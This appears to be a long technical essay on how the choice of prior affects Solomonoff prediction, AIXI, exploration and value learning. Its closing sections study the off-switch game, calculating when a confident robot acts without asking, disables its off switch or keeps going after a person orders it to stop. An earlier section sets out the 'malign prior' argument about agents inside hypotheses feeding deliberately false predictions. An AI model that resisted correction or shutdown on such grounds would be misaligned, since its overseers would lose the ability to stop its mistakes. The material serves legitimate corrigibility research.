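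The same trick can produce strange predictions about a person. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) contrasts natural machines with "gruesome" ones, on which a string that changes after ten identical bits is simpler than one that never changes. Suppose the program for "always yes" is 20 bits long on an ordinary machine. On a gruesome machine built like Müller's, it is 21 bits long, while the program for "yes ten times, then always no" is only 1 bit long. After ten yeses, the second rule has about a million times the weight of the first, so the agent confidently predicts a no.

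An eleventh yes refutes this rule, and the agent then predicts as it would on the ordinary machine. A designer could build in many more such rules, but only by making the translator longer. By the halving argument, a translator of 300 bits can raise the limit on wrong predictions by at most 300. That doesn't protect an agent with a record of 50 answers, because it could predict all 50 wrongly and still be within the limit.

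### The search for a natural machine

The gruesome machine looks contrived, so one might hope to define natural machines in a way that excludes it. Müller tried to weight every universal machine by how easily other machines imitate it. His bad machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading one bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million specific bits to imitate the bad one.

To turn this into weights, Müller feeds random bits to a universal machine. After each bit, the machine behaves like a new machine that takes the rest of the program as its input. This produces a random walk among machines, which avoids any that are no longer universal. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, these shares would be natural weights, and contrived machines would get very little weight.

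No such shares exist. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines in which the first turns into the second with probability 1/2, the second into the third with probability 3/4, the third into the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289. A walk that reaches the first machine therefore has at least that chance of moving along the chain forever, and the walk never settles into a stable pattern.

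Stable shares exist for some restricted sets of machines. In one example, every machine resets to a chosen machine whenever a chosen string appears in its input. But the shares depend on the chosen string and machine.

Müller also argues that any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will face a more general ambiguity. Relabelling the outputs of any set of machines by a computable rule, such as swapping the random string s with a million zeros, gives a new set whose machines imitate one another exactly as easily as the originals did. Ease of imitation therefore cannot favour one set over the other.

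Another proposal is to accept a machine only if short translators connect it with some reference machine in both directions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that this just moves the choice to the reference machine. One of the translators between an ordinary machine and Müller's bad one is about a million bits long, so the rule excludes the bad machine if the ordinary one is the reference, and vice versa.

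*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) avoids choosing a single machine by averaging the Solomonoff priors of all universal machines. Young proves that every such average is itself the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine, and that every Solomonoff prior is such an average. Averaging therefore replaces the choice of a machine with a choice of weights, which is no easier to justify.

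Young's approach does have a practical advantage, because an agent can update the weights on records of many people. Suppose these records are independent draws from one distribution, and the machine that generates them starts with a weight of 2⁻³⁰⁰. If the loss on each record is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to it, the agent's total loss is at most 300 bits more than that machine's. Over 1,000 people, this averages at most 0.3 bits per person. With enough data about other people, a poor choice of weights therefore adds little to the agent's loss when it predicts the next one.

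### Background knowledge

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, reply that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and that background knowledge makes the sequence long. An agent that has read a large library before it meets a person has much more to go on than ten answers. Hutter suggests either putting such knowledge before the observations or letting the machine consult it while running a program.

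Reading the library first helps if the agent makes most of its mistakes while it is still reading. A 300-bit translator can add at most 300 wrong predictions over the library and the person's answers combined, but many of those could fall on the person's answers. For example, the rule "people behave as the library describes until this person's tenth answer, and then do the opposite" fits every book in the library. The exception takes extra bits to describe on an ordinary machine, but on a gruesome machine the whole rule can be very short.

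The reply is therefore convincing for machines that nobody built with a particular future record in mind. That probably includes any machine a designer would choose in good faith, but the reply isn't guaranteed to hold for every universal machine.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, develop the idea further by giving the machine access to all the information available to the agent, which might include a snapshot of the web. They measure a program's length given that information, so long software can have a short description if a brief command can fetch it. They prove that, apart from a constant that depends on the machine, a predictor can have a lower total loss than the resulting Solomonoff predictor only to the extent that its own code contains further information about the data. They also prove that a short program can't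 be expected to create much of this information. A 100-bit program, for example, can create at most about 100 bits of it on average.

Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that nobody needs to worry about using the wrong machine, because if a better one is available, the background information will contain an interpreter for it. This greatly reduces the problem in practice, but the constant in their theorem and the length of the command that fetches the interpreter still depend on the machine. They note that one can choose a machine for which all these constants are small, but the designer still has to make that choice and decide what counts as background information.

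The search for a natural machine remains open in 2026. In March, Sterkenburg wrote that the choice of machine is widely seen as a main challenge for the theory. The papers by Young and by Ebtekar and colleagues, which appeared in August and September, reduce the harm a poor choice does to prediction, but they don't identify a correct machine.

### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the Solomonoff prior can also point to the merging theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. Two Solomonoff priors never differ by more than a constant factor, so neither rules out anything the other allows, and their predictions converge with probability 1, although Sterkenburg notes that they never agree on some exceptional sequences. But no algorithm can calculate a Solomonoff prior. To find the shortest program for a string, one would have to know which of the shorter programs still running will eventually output it, and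 no general method can determine this.

The usual response is to approximate, for example by stopping the search for programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that this undermines the first response, because the approximations need not converge. His argument uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, the construction builds an endless sequence by repeatedly adding whichever of two answers the predictor rates less likely. A computer can produce this sequence because it can run the predictor. But the predictor never gives the next answer a probability above 1/2, so it gives the first n answers a probability of at most 2^(−n), and the whole sequence a probability of zero.

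Every computable prior therefore rules out some computable sequence, and two computable priors may rule out different ones, in which case the merging theorem no longer applies. Neth mentions an extreme case in which one prior treats every bit as a fair coin flip and another gives probability 1 to every bit being 0. After a thousand zeros, the first prior still gives the next zero a probability of only 1/2. Neth also cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which shows that if one prior allows something the other rules out, the first must give positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

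Requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same things would give them a shared substantive assumption about the world, which the Solomonoff prior was meant to avoid. One could instead treat the uncomputable prior as the agent's real prior and the approximation as a tool for calculating with it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have such a prior, since it can only represent and act on probabilities that it can compute.

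Sterkenburg describes a related difficulty. A program can produce a series of estimates that converge to the Solomonoff prediction, but a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. An agent has to stop at some estimate to act. If it follows a computable rule for when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which Putnam's construction defeats.

The dilemma removes a guarantee, but it doesn't show that two good approximations will give different predictions about real people. Putnam's sequence is built to contradict each prediction, and few people answer that way unless they are trying to outwit the agent. For most records, two approximations that search the same programs for slightly different lengths of time will probably give similar predictions.

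### What makes the prior universal?

Sterkenburg argues that the prior predicts well because of its dominance rather than its preference for simple hypotheses. Dominance means that, for every hypothesis in the class, the prior gives each string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it, and the error bounds follow from this property alone.

He supports this view with a theorem about ways to construct Solomonoff priors. One can feed a machine bits from any computable distribution that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, rather than fair coin flips, and get the same class of priors. A program's length then no longer determines its weight. A weighted average of all the hypotheses, with any computable set of positive weights, also gives this class. Simplicity is therefore one way to describe these priors, and the theorem gives no reason to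 think that simplicity explains why they predict well.

Dominance is a stronger form of Cromwell's rule that sets a minimum weight for each hypothesis. The designer can choose the ranking above that minimum. The minimum is valuable for prediction. Hutter shows that a Solomonoff predictor does almost as well as any Bayesian model a computer can run, even if the true process is uncomputable. For example, if a Bayesian IRL model takes 5,000 bits to describe, the Solomonoff predictor's total loss is at most about 5,000 bits higher than the model's, however many of the person's choices it observes.

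Sterkenburg is sceptical even about this kind of universality. The prior dominates every hypothesis in a class that mathematicians chose largely because it contains a dominating member. No computable predictor does as well on all computable sequences, so he concludes that no universal method of prediction exists.

### Programs that contain agents

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, has argued that the Solomonoff prior may be malign, meaning that intelligent agents inside some of its hypotheses could deliberately distort its predictions. The argument has four main premises:

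1. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent life develops in some of them. The prior has no penalty for running time, so these programs count in full.
2. To produce a string of predictions, such a program must also specify where in its universe to read the output. Agents living there could work out which places are easiest to specify and write whatever they like in them.
3. Some of these agents would want to influence decisions made elsewhere by anyone using the prior. They would predict accurately for a long time to keep their weight, then give a false prediction when it served their purposes.
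4. These programs would be at least as short as the honest explanation of the data, which has to describe the laws of our universe and the location of the observer within it.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. If the honest explanation is 10 bits longer than the manipulated one, it has about a thousandth of the weight, and the manipulators largely control the prediction. If it is 10 bits shorter, they have almost no influence. The manipulators may save bits by concentrating on observers whose decisions are important, while an honest program has to pick out one observer among a huge number. But the manipulators have to divide their efforts among many possible targets, and different groups of them may want different things. Nobody can calculate which explanation is shorter, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. The answer may also depend on the reference machine, since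 the honest explanation may be much shorter on a machine with access to background knowledge about our universe.

A second objection is that the manipulators might misjudge what the agent will do. An agent that uses the exact Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so nobody inside a computable universe could simulate it, and the manipulators would have to reason about it in general terms. If the agent instead uses an approximation with a strict time limit, a program that simulates an entire universe may not finish in time to affect the result.

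The error bounds also limit how many wrong predictions the manipulators can cause. If the correct explanation is 1,000 bits long and the data follow a fixed rule, the agent will make at most 1,000 wrong predictions, whoever causes them. That is reassuring if each mistake does little harm, but a single false prediction might lead an agent to take an irreversible action, and the manipulators could wait for that opportunity. The exact prior may have this weakness, but the argument's premises are too uncertain to show that a practical system would share it.

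### The same answers from different values

Rathmanner and Hutter focus on prediction because they argue that good decisions depend only on predictions, not on the models behind them. That is reasonable if everything the agent cares about will eventually appear in its observations, but a value-learning agent cares about a reward function, which it never observes directly.

Suppose the two motives from the lunch example, health and sweet taste, each correspond to a program that writes the same record of lunches. On any given machine, the odds between them depend only on the lengths of the two programs. If the health program is two bits shorter, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of health, which is above the 3 to 1 needed to justify the bitter medicine, so the agent gives it. If the health program is only one bit shorter, the odds are 2 to 1, and the agent withholds the medicine.

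A difference of one bit can therefore reverse the decision, and changing the machine can make a far larger difference. With a 300-bit translator in each direction, one program can become up to 300 bits longer while the other becomes up to 300 bits shorter, so the odds can change by a factor of up to 2⁶⁰⁰. A simple redescription of the hypotheses changes their Solomonoff weights by at most a constant factor, which Hutter counts as an advantage over uniform priors. But here that factor remains no matter how many lunches the predictor observes.

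The agent could tell these two programs apart if it could watch the person decide whether to take a bitter medicine, because the programs predict different choices. But no behaviour could distinguish a planner and reward function from Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed versions of both. Two agents with different reference machines could therefore agree about everything the person will ever do and still try to give them opposite things.

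A program that predicts a person's answers doesn't need a part labelled as the reward function. So the agent needs a further rule for extracting the person's values from the code, and the invariance theorem does not limit how much the results of two such rules can differ.

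## Does the prior matter more when the agent also acts?

An agent that acts partly chooses what it observes, while a predictor receives the next observation whatever it believes. The agent's prior can therefore determine which of its errors it ever discovers. Acting can make the prior matter less, because the agent can run tests that give it evidence it would never get from watching a person. It can also make the prior matter far more, because a false belief can discourage the agent from running the test that would correct it.

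### The medicine as a test

For the two agents that disagreed about the bitter medicine, no number of lunches could change the odds that the person cares about health rather than sweet taste. Giving the medicine could change those odds, if the person's reaction shows which of the two they care about. Agent B, with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of health, gives the medicine and finds out. Agent A, with odds of 1 to 1, withholds it and learns nothing, so at the next illness it has the same odds and withholds the medicine again.

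Agent A does better if it looks ahead. Let p be its probability that the person values health, and suppose it expects n more illnesses after this one. A first dose is worth +1 with probability p and −3 otherwise. If the person turns out to value health, each of the n later doses is worth another 1, and if not, the agent stops. The expected total is p(n + 4) − 3, which is positive if p is above 3/(n + 4).

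| Later illnesses expected | Probability of health needed before a first dose |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

When p is 50 percent, agent A will give a first dose if it expects at least three more illnesses. Planning ahead therefore lets an agent overcome many poor priors. But an agent that starts below the threshold for giving a first dose stays below it, because nothing changes p and the threshold rises as fewer illnesses remain.

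The calculation also assumes that a mistaken dose does harm only once. If the loss of 3 recurred at every later illness, the threshold would be 75 percent no matter how many illnesses were still to come. A belief that an action does permanent harm is therefore especially hard to correct by planning ahead.

*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) points out that the same problem arises in recommendation systems. If a system's initial beliefs lead it never to show an article, it gets no clicks that could prove those beliefs wrong.

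### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that plans ahead perfectly. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program can express, and it predicts with their weighted average,

ξ(observations | actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(observations | actions), summed over environments ν.

The usual weight w(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)), as in the Solomonoff prior. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ. Below, the value of a policy means this total, rescaled so that getting the maximum reward at every step gives a value of 1. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers use it as a model of an ideal learning agent.

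*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) contrasts AIXI with Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of prior open, and describes AIXI as "essentially uniquely defined". That description leaves out the choice of reference machine. The omission is fairly harmless for prediction, because the invariance theorem limits the effect of changing the machine. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such theorem can hold for AIXI.

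As AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value. But it generally doesn't learn the value of actions it never takes, so a bad prior can make it avoid good actions and never discover the mistake.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary prior ξ and any policy that a computer can carry out, however foolish. They add one more world, ν, which behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, ν gives a reward of 0 at every step for ever. The new prior is

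ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory permits, and only their ratio matters. Rescaled, they are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.

While the agent obeys the policy, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, as it was for health and sweet taste at lunch, and the posterior probability of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). Departing from the policy has value 0 if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε). Obeying has the same expected value under ν as under the ordinary prior ξ. The agent therefore obeys as long as that value is greater than ε.

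With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99 percent sure that it is in the punishing world, so it values leaving its routine at no more than 0.0099 of the maximum reward. Suppose the routine earns 2 percent of the maximum and an alternative would actually earn 90 percent. The agent values the alternative at about 0.009 and the routine at 0.02, so it keeps to the routine. It leaves only if the reward it expects from the routine falls to about 1 percent of the maximum.

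In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep it following a policy that gets only every third bit right, although guessing at random would get half right. In a maze, the same kind of prior can keep it walking around any loop that gives some reward.

By the usual measure, the dogmatic prior is barely distorted, though it may seem as contrived as the gruesome machines that predict a sudden change after ten identical answers. With ε = 0.01, its machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. In the other direction, the translator is about as long as a description of the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, which is short if the policy is simple. A rule that accepts only machines with short translators might therefore accept this one. Seven extra bits could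 cause a predictor to make about seven more mistakes in total, whereas the agent in the example above loses 88 percent of the maximum reward at every step.

However, a Bayesian agent eventually acts optimally despite a bad prior if it can always return to any state it has left and its planning horizon keeps growing. No punishment lasts forever in such an environment, so exploring takes up a shrinking share of the time the agent cares about. With a bounded horizon, the dogmatic prior can still trap the agent.

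### Stopping too soon under any prior

Even a sensible prior leaves a milder version of this problem. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, presents a theorem by Laurent Orseau that applies to every prior over all computable environments. In the proof, one action gives a reward of 1/2 each time, and the other sends the agent down a long corridor with no reward. The agent eventually stops entering the corridor, which is correct if the corridor always stays empty. But another computable environment is identical up to that point, and from then on the corridor leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In that environment, the agent falls short of the best possible value by 1/2 forever.

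Orseau called this the "good enough effect". The prior affects when the agent stops exploring, but no prior makes it explore enough for every environment. This is a worst-case result about an environment that changes just after the agent stops checking, so it doesn't show that AIXI would do badly in a typical one.

The thesis also explains why a value-learning agent may be better off than AIXI in this respect. A Bayesian agent can learn to act optimally from a history produced by another policy, if that policy explores enough. People try new foods and new routes for their own reasons, so an agent that watches them gets data it would never have gathered itself. This helps only with things people try, not with options open only to the agent.

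More recent theory has similar limits. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. If the true world is among their hypotheses, groups of these agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds as well as possible to its own beliefs. The agents can still hold false beliefs about actions that none of them takes.

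### Indifference and intelligence

Leike and Hutter's second construction, the indifference prior, makes an agent regard all policies as equally good. It works only if the agent has a finite lifetime of m steps. With two actions, 0 and 1, the machine first reads m independent random bits, one for each step and each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the two actions before passing the agent's choice to the ordinary machine. The agent therefore expects the same rewards whatever it does, and its behaviour depends entirely on how its designer told it to break ties.

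This prior is easier to dismiss than the dogmatic one. Its machine needs m extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, where m is the number of decisions the agent will make, so 10,000 decisions require a 10,000-bit distortion. The result no longer holds if the agent lives longer than the machine's designer planned for.

A third construction, from Leike's thesis, shows that even two machines that compute the same thing can lead to different actions. AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI, follows only programs that come with a proof that they never overstate their own value. Leike's machine runs a search for a contradiction in arithmetic alongside each program, and would output an impossibly high value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, so the machine's output always matches the ordinary machine's. But by Gödel's theorem, the proof system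 cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot certify any program on this machine, and AIXItl is left with no program to follow.

These results also undermine a well-known definition of intelligence. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed scoring a policy by its average value over all computable environments,

intelligence of π = Σ w(ν) × (value of π in ν), summed over environments ν,

with more weight on simpler environments. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test and the agent use the same reference machine. With a suitable dogmatic prior, however, AIXI can score almost as low as any policy can on somebody else's test.

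The test's weights can also be chosen so that AIXI scores badly. For example, an environment with a weight of 0.999 could give a reward of 0 forever after AIXI's first action and a reward of 1 forever after any other first action. AIXI would then score less than 0.001, while any policy that starts differently would score more than 0.999. On a suitably chosen machine, even a policy of doing nothing comes close to the top score. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a machine.

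### Making the agent explore

The natural remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would under its plan. Leike's thesis proves that Thompson sampling does this well enough to overcome a bad prior in the long run. A Thompson-sampling agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. As long as the prior gives the true environment positive probability, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero.

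The reason is easiest to see when the environments involve no chance. If the agent draws an environment that overestimates the rewards, it receives less than predicted, and that environment's probability drops. Following the policy of an environment that underestimates the rewards may not reveal the error. But the agent will sometimes draw another environment with a better policy, and the higher rewards it then receives lower the probability of the pessimistic one.

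With the dogmatic prior and ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred comes from the ordinary hypotheses. As soon as one of these draws leads the agent to depart from its routine without punishment, the agent can rule out the punishing world. If the punishing world is real, however, the first departure leaves the agent with a reward of 0 for ever. This isn't a failure under the theorem, because every policy then earns 0 and the agent's value equals the best value still available.

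Exploration can greatly reduce an agent's reward even without such traps, as an example in the thesis shows. The agent has n + 1 options. The first always gives a reward of 1 − ε, one of the others always gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always takes the first option never finds the best one, but over 100 rounds it earns only 1 less in total than if it had always taken the best option. A Thompson-sampling agent tries about 50 options before it finds the best one, so it loses about 50. It is therefore sometimes right for an agent to act on its prior and stop exploring.

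Other remedies have related drawbacks. A knowledge-seeking agent values information instead of reward, so it learns what would happen under policies it doesn't follow, but it may do great damage while learning. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, mostly follows the Bayesian plan and interrupts it with bursts of exploration. Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp has to take actions it already considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Optimistic agents act on a favourable hypothesis that they have not yet excluded. They therefore aren't deterred by unfounded fears, but they can fall into traps when the hypothesis is false.

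These losses are manageable if the environment always lets the agent recover from mistakes. Leike proves that in such environments, under mild conditions on discounting, the total regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than the number of steps. But when an agent acts on someone's behalf, that person bears the losses from its experiments, and some experiments on people can't be undone.

### A slightly wrong prior over a hundred choices

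The results about AIXI concern extreme priors and unlimited time. Results on bandit problems come closer to measuring the effect of moderate errors in the prior over a limited time. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know, like the gambler with four slot machines. An agent using Thompson sampling draws one possible set of averages from its posterior and takes the option with the highest average in that draw.

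A news site that recommends articles to a new reader faces such a problem, and it may get only a few attempts before the reader leaves. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved that a wrong prior costs Thompson sampling at most

2 × H² × TV × B.

H is the number of choices, TV is the total variation distance between the right and wrong priors, and B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of two options. The comparison is with Thompson sampling under the right prior, not with an agent that always takes the best option, and it averages over problems drawn from the right prior.

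With 100 choices, a distance of 0.001 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 2 × 10,000 × 0.001 × 1 = 20, out of a possible 100. The proof shows where such a large number comes from:

1. If two priors are 0.001 apart, the posteriors are on average at most 0.002 apart after any number of rounds. (Sprungk's bound can be much larger because it covers a single dataset, including an unlucky one.)
2. Thompson sampling takes each option with the posterior probability that it is the best. The wrong prior therefore changes the agent's choice with a probability of at most 0.002 per round, or 0.2 over 100 rounds.
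3. Once the two agents' histories differ, the loss can be at most 100. Multiplying this by 0.2 gives 20.

| Choices | Probability that the wrong prior changes the history | Limit on the loss | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | At most 0.02 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100 | At most 0.2 | 20 | 20% |
| 500 | At most 1 | 500 | 100% |

At 500 choices the limit is uninformative, since no agent could lose more than 500. But the loss can grow with the square of the number of choices, as the limit allows. Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of priors for which the loss is about half of H² × TV when there are many more options than choices. For 100 choices and a distance of 0.001, that would be about 5.

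Part of this sensitivity comes from Thompson sampling itself. An agent could instead compute the best plan for all 100 choices under the wrong prior. Moving the prior by 0.001 changes the expected total of any fixed plan by at most 0.1, so the plan that looks best is at most 0.2 worse than the one that really is best. This limit is a hundredth of the one for Thompson sampling, but such plans are usually too hard to compute. The limit also applies only to the average loss. If the prior leaves out one person in a thousand, that person could lose all 100 while the average loss is only 0.1. The argument also doesn't help with a dogmatic prior, because such a prior is nearly as far from the ordinary one as two priors can be.

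Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a problem with six options and ten choices per episode. The options fell into two groups, with related rewards within each group. An agent that estimated both the averages and the correlations from thousands of earlier episodes earned almost as much reward as one that knew the right prior. An agent that estimated only the averages levelled off at a much lower reward. In interactions this short, it mattered whether the prior included the correlations between options.

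### Why the long run looks better

Cai and colleagues explain that a loss that grows with the square of the number of rounds is compatible with older theorems about Thompson sampling. Those theorems show that if the prior rules nothing out, total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the loss per round falls to zero. They apply to a fixed problem as the number of rounds grows, while the newer bound allows a different worst case for each number of rounds. In these worst cases, the prior may give the truth less and less probability as the number of rounds increases.

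A 2016 result by Liu and Li shows that if a bad prior gives the truth a probability of ρ, total regret over H rounds can be around √(H/ρ), ignoring a constant factor. With ρ fixed at 0.01, the formula gives a regret of 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, or 10 percent of the maximum reward, and this share falls to 1 percent over a million rounds. If ρ is instead 1/H, the formula gives H, so the share stays the same however many rounds there are.

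Under Thompson sampling, the agent therefore rarely chooses an option that looks hopeless under the prior, but it still can. If the chance is one in a thousand each round, the agent will take a thousand rounds on average to try the option. That is soon enough if it makes a million recommendations, but an agent that makes 100 choices for one person has less than a 10 percent chance of trying it at all.

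Cai and colleagues also derive a limit on regret per round, measured against the best option in hindsight:

√(k ln k / 2T) + √(k × D / 2),

where k is the number of options, T is the number of rounds and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the wrong prior from the right one for each option. With ten options and D = 0.001, the first term is 0.034 after 10,000 rounds and 0.003 after a million. The second term, which is the penalty for the wrong prior, stays at 0.071.

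This limit on total loss grows in proportion to T instead of T², but it requires the two priors to be close in a stricter sense. If the wrong prior rules out something that the right one allows, D is infinite and the formula gives no finite limit. The older theorems show that a fixed prior that rules nothing out will eventually stop mattering in a bandit problem, so the constant penalty doesn't mean that every wrong prior does permanent damage.

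### Agents unsure of their own utility function

AIXI receives its rewards from outside, so it needs a prior only over environments. An agent that has to learn what is valuable also needs a prior over possible values, and experience can't always correct that second prior.

In Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal, the designer has to supply a prior over what will happen and a rule that turns each history of actions and observations into probabilities for utility functions. Experience can improve the predictions, at least for actions the agent takes, but it can't correct the rule, because the agent never observes utility itself. If the rule treats a smile as evidence that the person values health, more smiles will only make the agent surer of that. The rule plays the same role as the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say an agent needs.

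Everitt and Hutter's agent needs a prior C over utility functions as well as beliefs about the world, and it treats rewards as evidence about the true utility function. A reward received in a state counts against every utility function that assigns that state a different utility, so if rewards are accurate, experience can correct C about the states the agent visits. The agent's beliefs about the utility of states it avoids can change only through what it learns elsewhere.

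A dogmatic prior over values can therefore trap this agent just as one over environments traps AIXI. Suppose C gives probability 0.99 to a utility function that matches the true one in every state the agent's routine produces and is 0 everywhere else. The true utility function, which never exceeds 1, gets the remaining 0.01. Every reward along the routine fits both functions, so the odds stay at 99 to 1, and leaving the routine is worth at most 0.01. The rule against tampering with evidence doesn't help, because the agent tampers with nothing. A designer who wanted an agent to be wary of unfamiliar situations might choose a prior quite close to this one.

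Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, let AIXI pursue any continuous utility function over whole histories. Continuity means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to utility. Without it, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent can act only once and gets utility 1 − 1/t for acting at step t, it always gains by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever. The designer supplies the utility function and the agent never revises it, so experience cannot correct a mistake in it.

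The ignorance in the title concerns the probability that AIXI leaves unassigned because some of its hypotheses are programs that stop producing output. One can read this missing probability as the agent's chance of dying or as ignorance about what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for the first reading. For the second, they study a cautious rule that assumes the worst continuation the agent considers possible.

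In their example, the best action depends on whether stopping means death or ignorance. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a probability of 1/2 that the hypothesis stops predicting before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, and the weight halves with each step. Always taking action 1 is therefore worth 1. If stopping means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent should take action 1. If stopping means ignorance, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every step from then on, since 1 is the smallest reward in this example. Under the cautious rule, action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent should take it.

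The agent can't safely find out which reading is right. If it interprets the missing probability as death, it takes action 1 and never collects evidence about action 2. If it interprets the missing probability as ignorance, it takes action 2 and, if that reading is wrong, will probably die before it can learn from the mistake.

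## Can a wrong prior make an agent disregard correction?

A person may notice a mistake that a value-learning agent can't discover itself, and order it to stop. The agent treats the order as evidence about what the person wants. If its prior leaves enough doubt, the agent has a reason to obey, and even to ask before it acts, but if the prior is too confident, the agent can conclude that the person is wrong.

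### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game to analyse when a robot will let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. The person knows U, which may be positive or negative, but the robot has only a prior over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Acting at once stands for anything that bypasses the person, such as disabling the off switch.

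A rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so a proposal is worth whichever is larger, U or 0. A robot that doesn't ask will act if its average estimate of U is positive and switch itself off otherwise. The gain from deferring to the person is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average under the robot's prior. The gain is never negative. It is positive whenever the prior gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes, because the person might then prevent a mistake.

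The gain from asking depends heavily on the prior. Suppose two robots have normal priors for U, both with a mean of 1. The first has a standard deviation of 1, so it puts the chance that the action is harmful at 16 percent and gains about 0.083 by asking. The second has a standard deviation of 0.25, so it puts the chance of harm at about 3 in 100,000 and gains about 0.000002.

If asking carries no penalty, both robots ask. But Freedman and Gleave (2022) point out in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that people need time to consider each proposal, and that a household robot that asked before picking up every mug would be practically useless. If asking carries a penalty of 0.01, the first robot still asks and the second acts without asking. When the mean is 1, a robot asks despite this penalty only if its standard deviation is at least about 0.58.

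The robot's calculation does not depend on the action's true value. If U is actually −2, the second robot takes the harmful action, although the person would have stopped it if asked.

### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a Boltzmann-rational person, who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−αU)) and so errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's prior is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring becomes

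σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S is the average rate at which the person's probability of allowing the action rises with U, so the first term measures how much better the person is than chance at telling good actions from bad ones. C is the probability that the person overrules what the robot would have done without asking. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if it were overruled equally often at random.

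The two terms are equal when α = 2|μ|/σ², so the robot defers only to people whose α is higher than that. The threshold is 2 for the first robot and 32 for the second.

| The person's α | Chance of allowing an action worth 1 | First robot's gain from deferring | Second robot's gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 100% | 0.083 | 0.000002 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.059 | −0.022 |
| 2 | 88% | 0 | −0.115 |
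| 1 | 73% | −0.125 | −0.26 |

A robot with a negative gain prefers to bypass the person, and sometimes it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But the second robot would bypass almost every adult as well.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the calculation to any prior and any pattern of errors. If the person gives wrong answers at the same rate whatever is at stake, the first robot defers as long as that rate is below about 7 percent, while the second defers only if it is below about 2 in a million.

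Suppose, with the same numbers, that the robots are free to ignore orders. A person who is wrong 1 percent of the time tells both to stop. The first robot's estimate of U falls from 1 to −0.43, so it stops. The second robot's estimate falls only to 0.997, so it carries on, because it considers a mistaken order far more likely than a harmful action. Two more orders would make it stop if each were independent evidence, but someone who repeats an order is usually repeating the same judgement.

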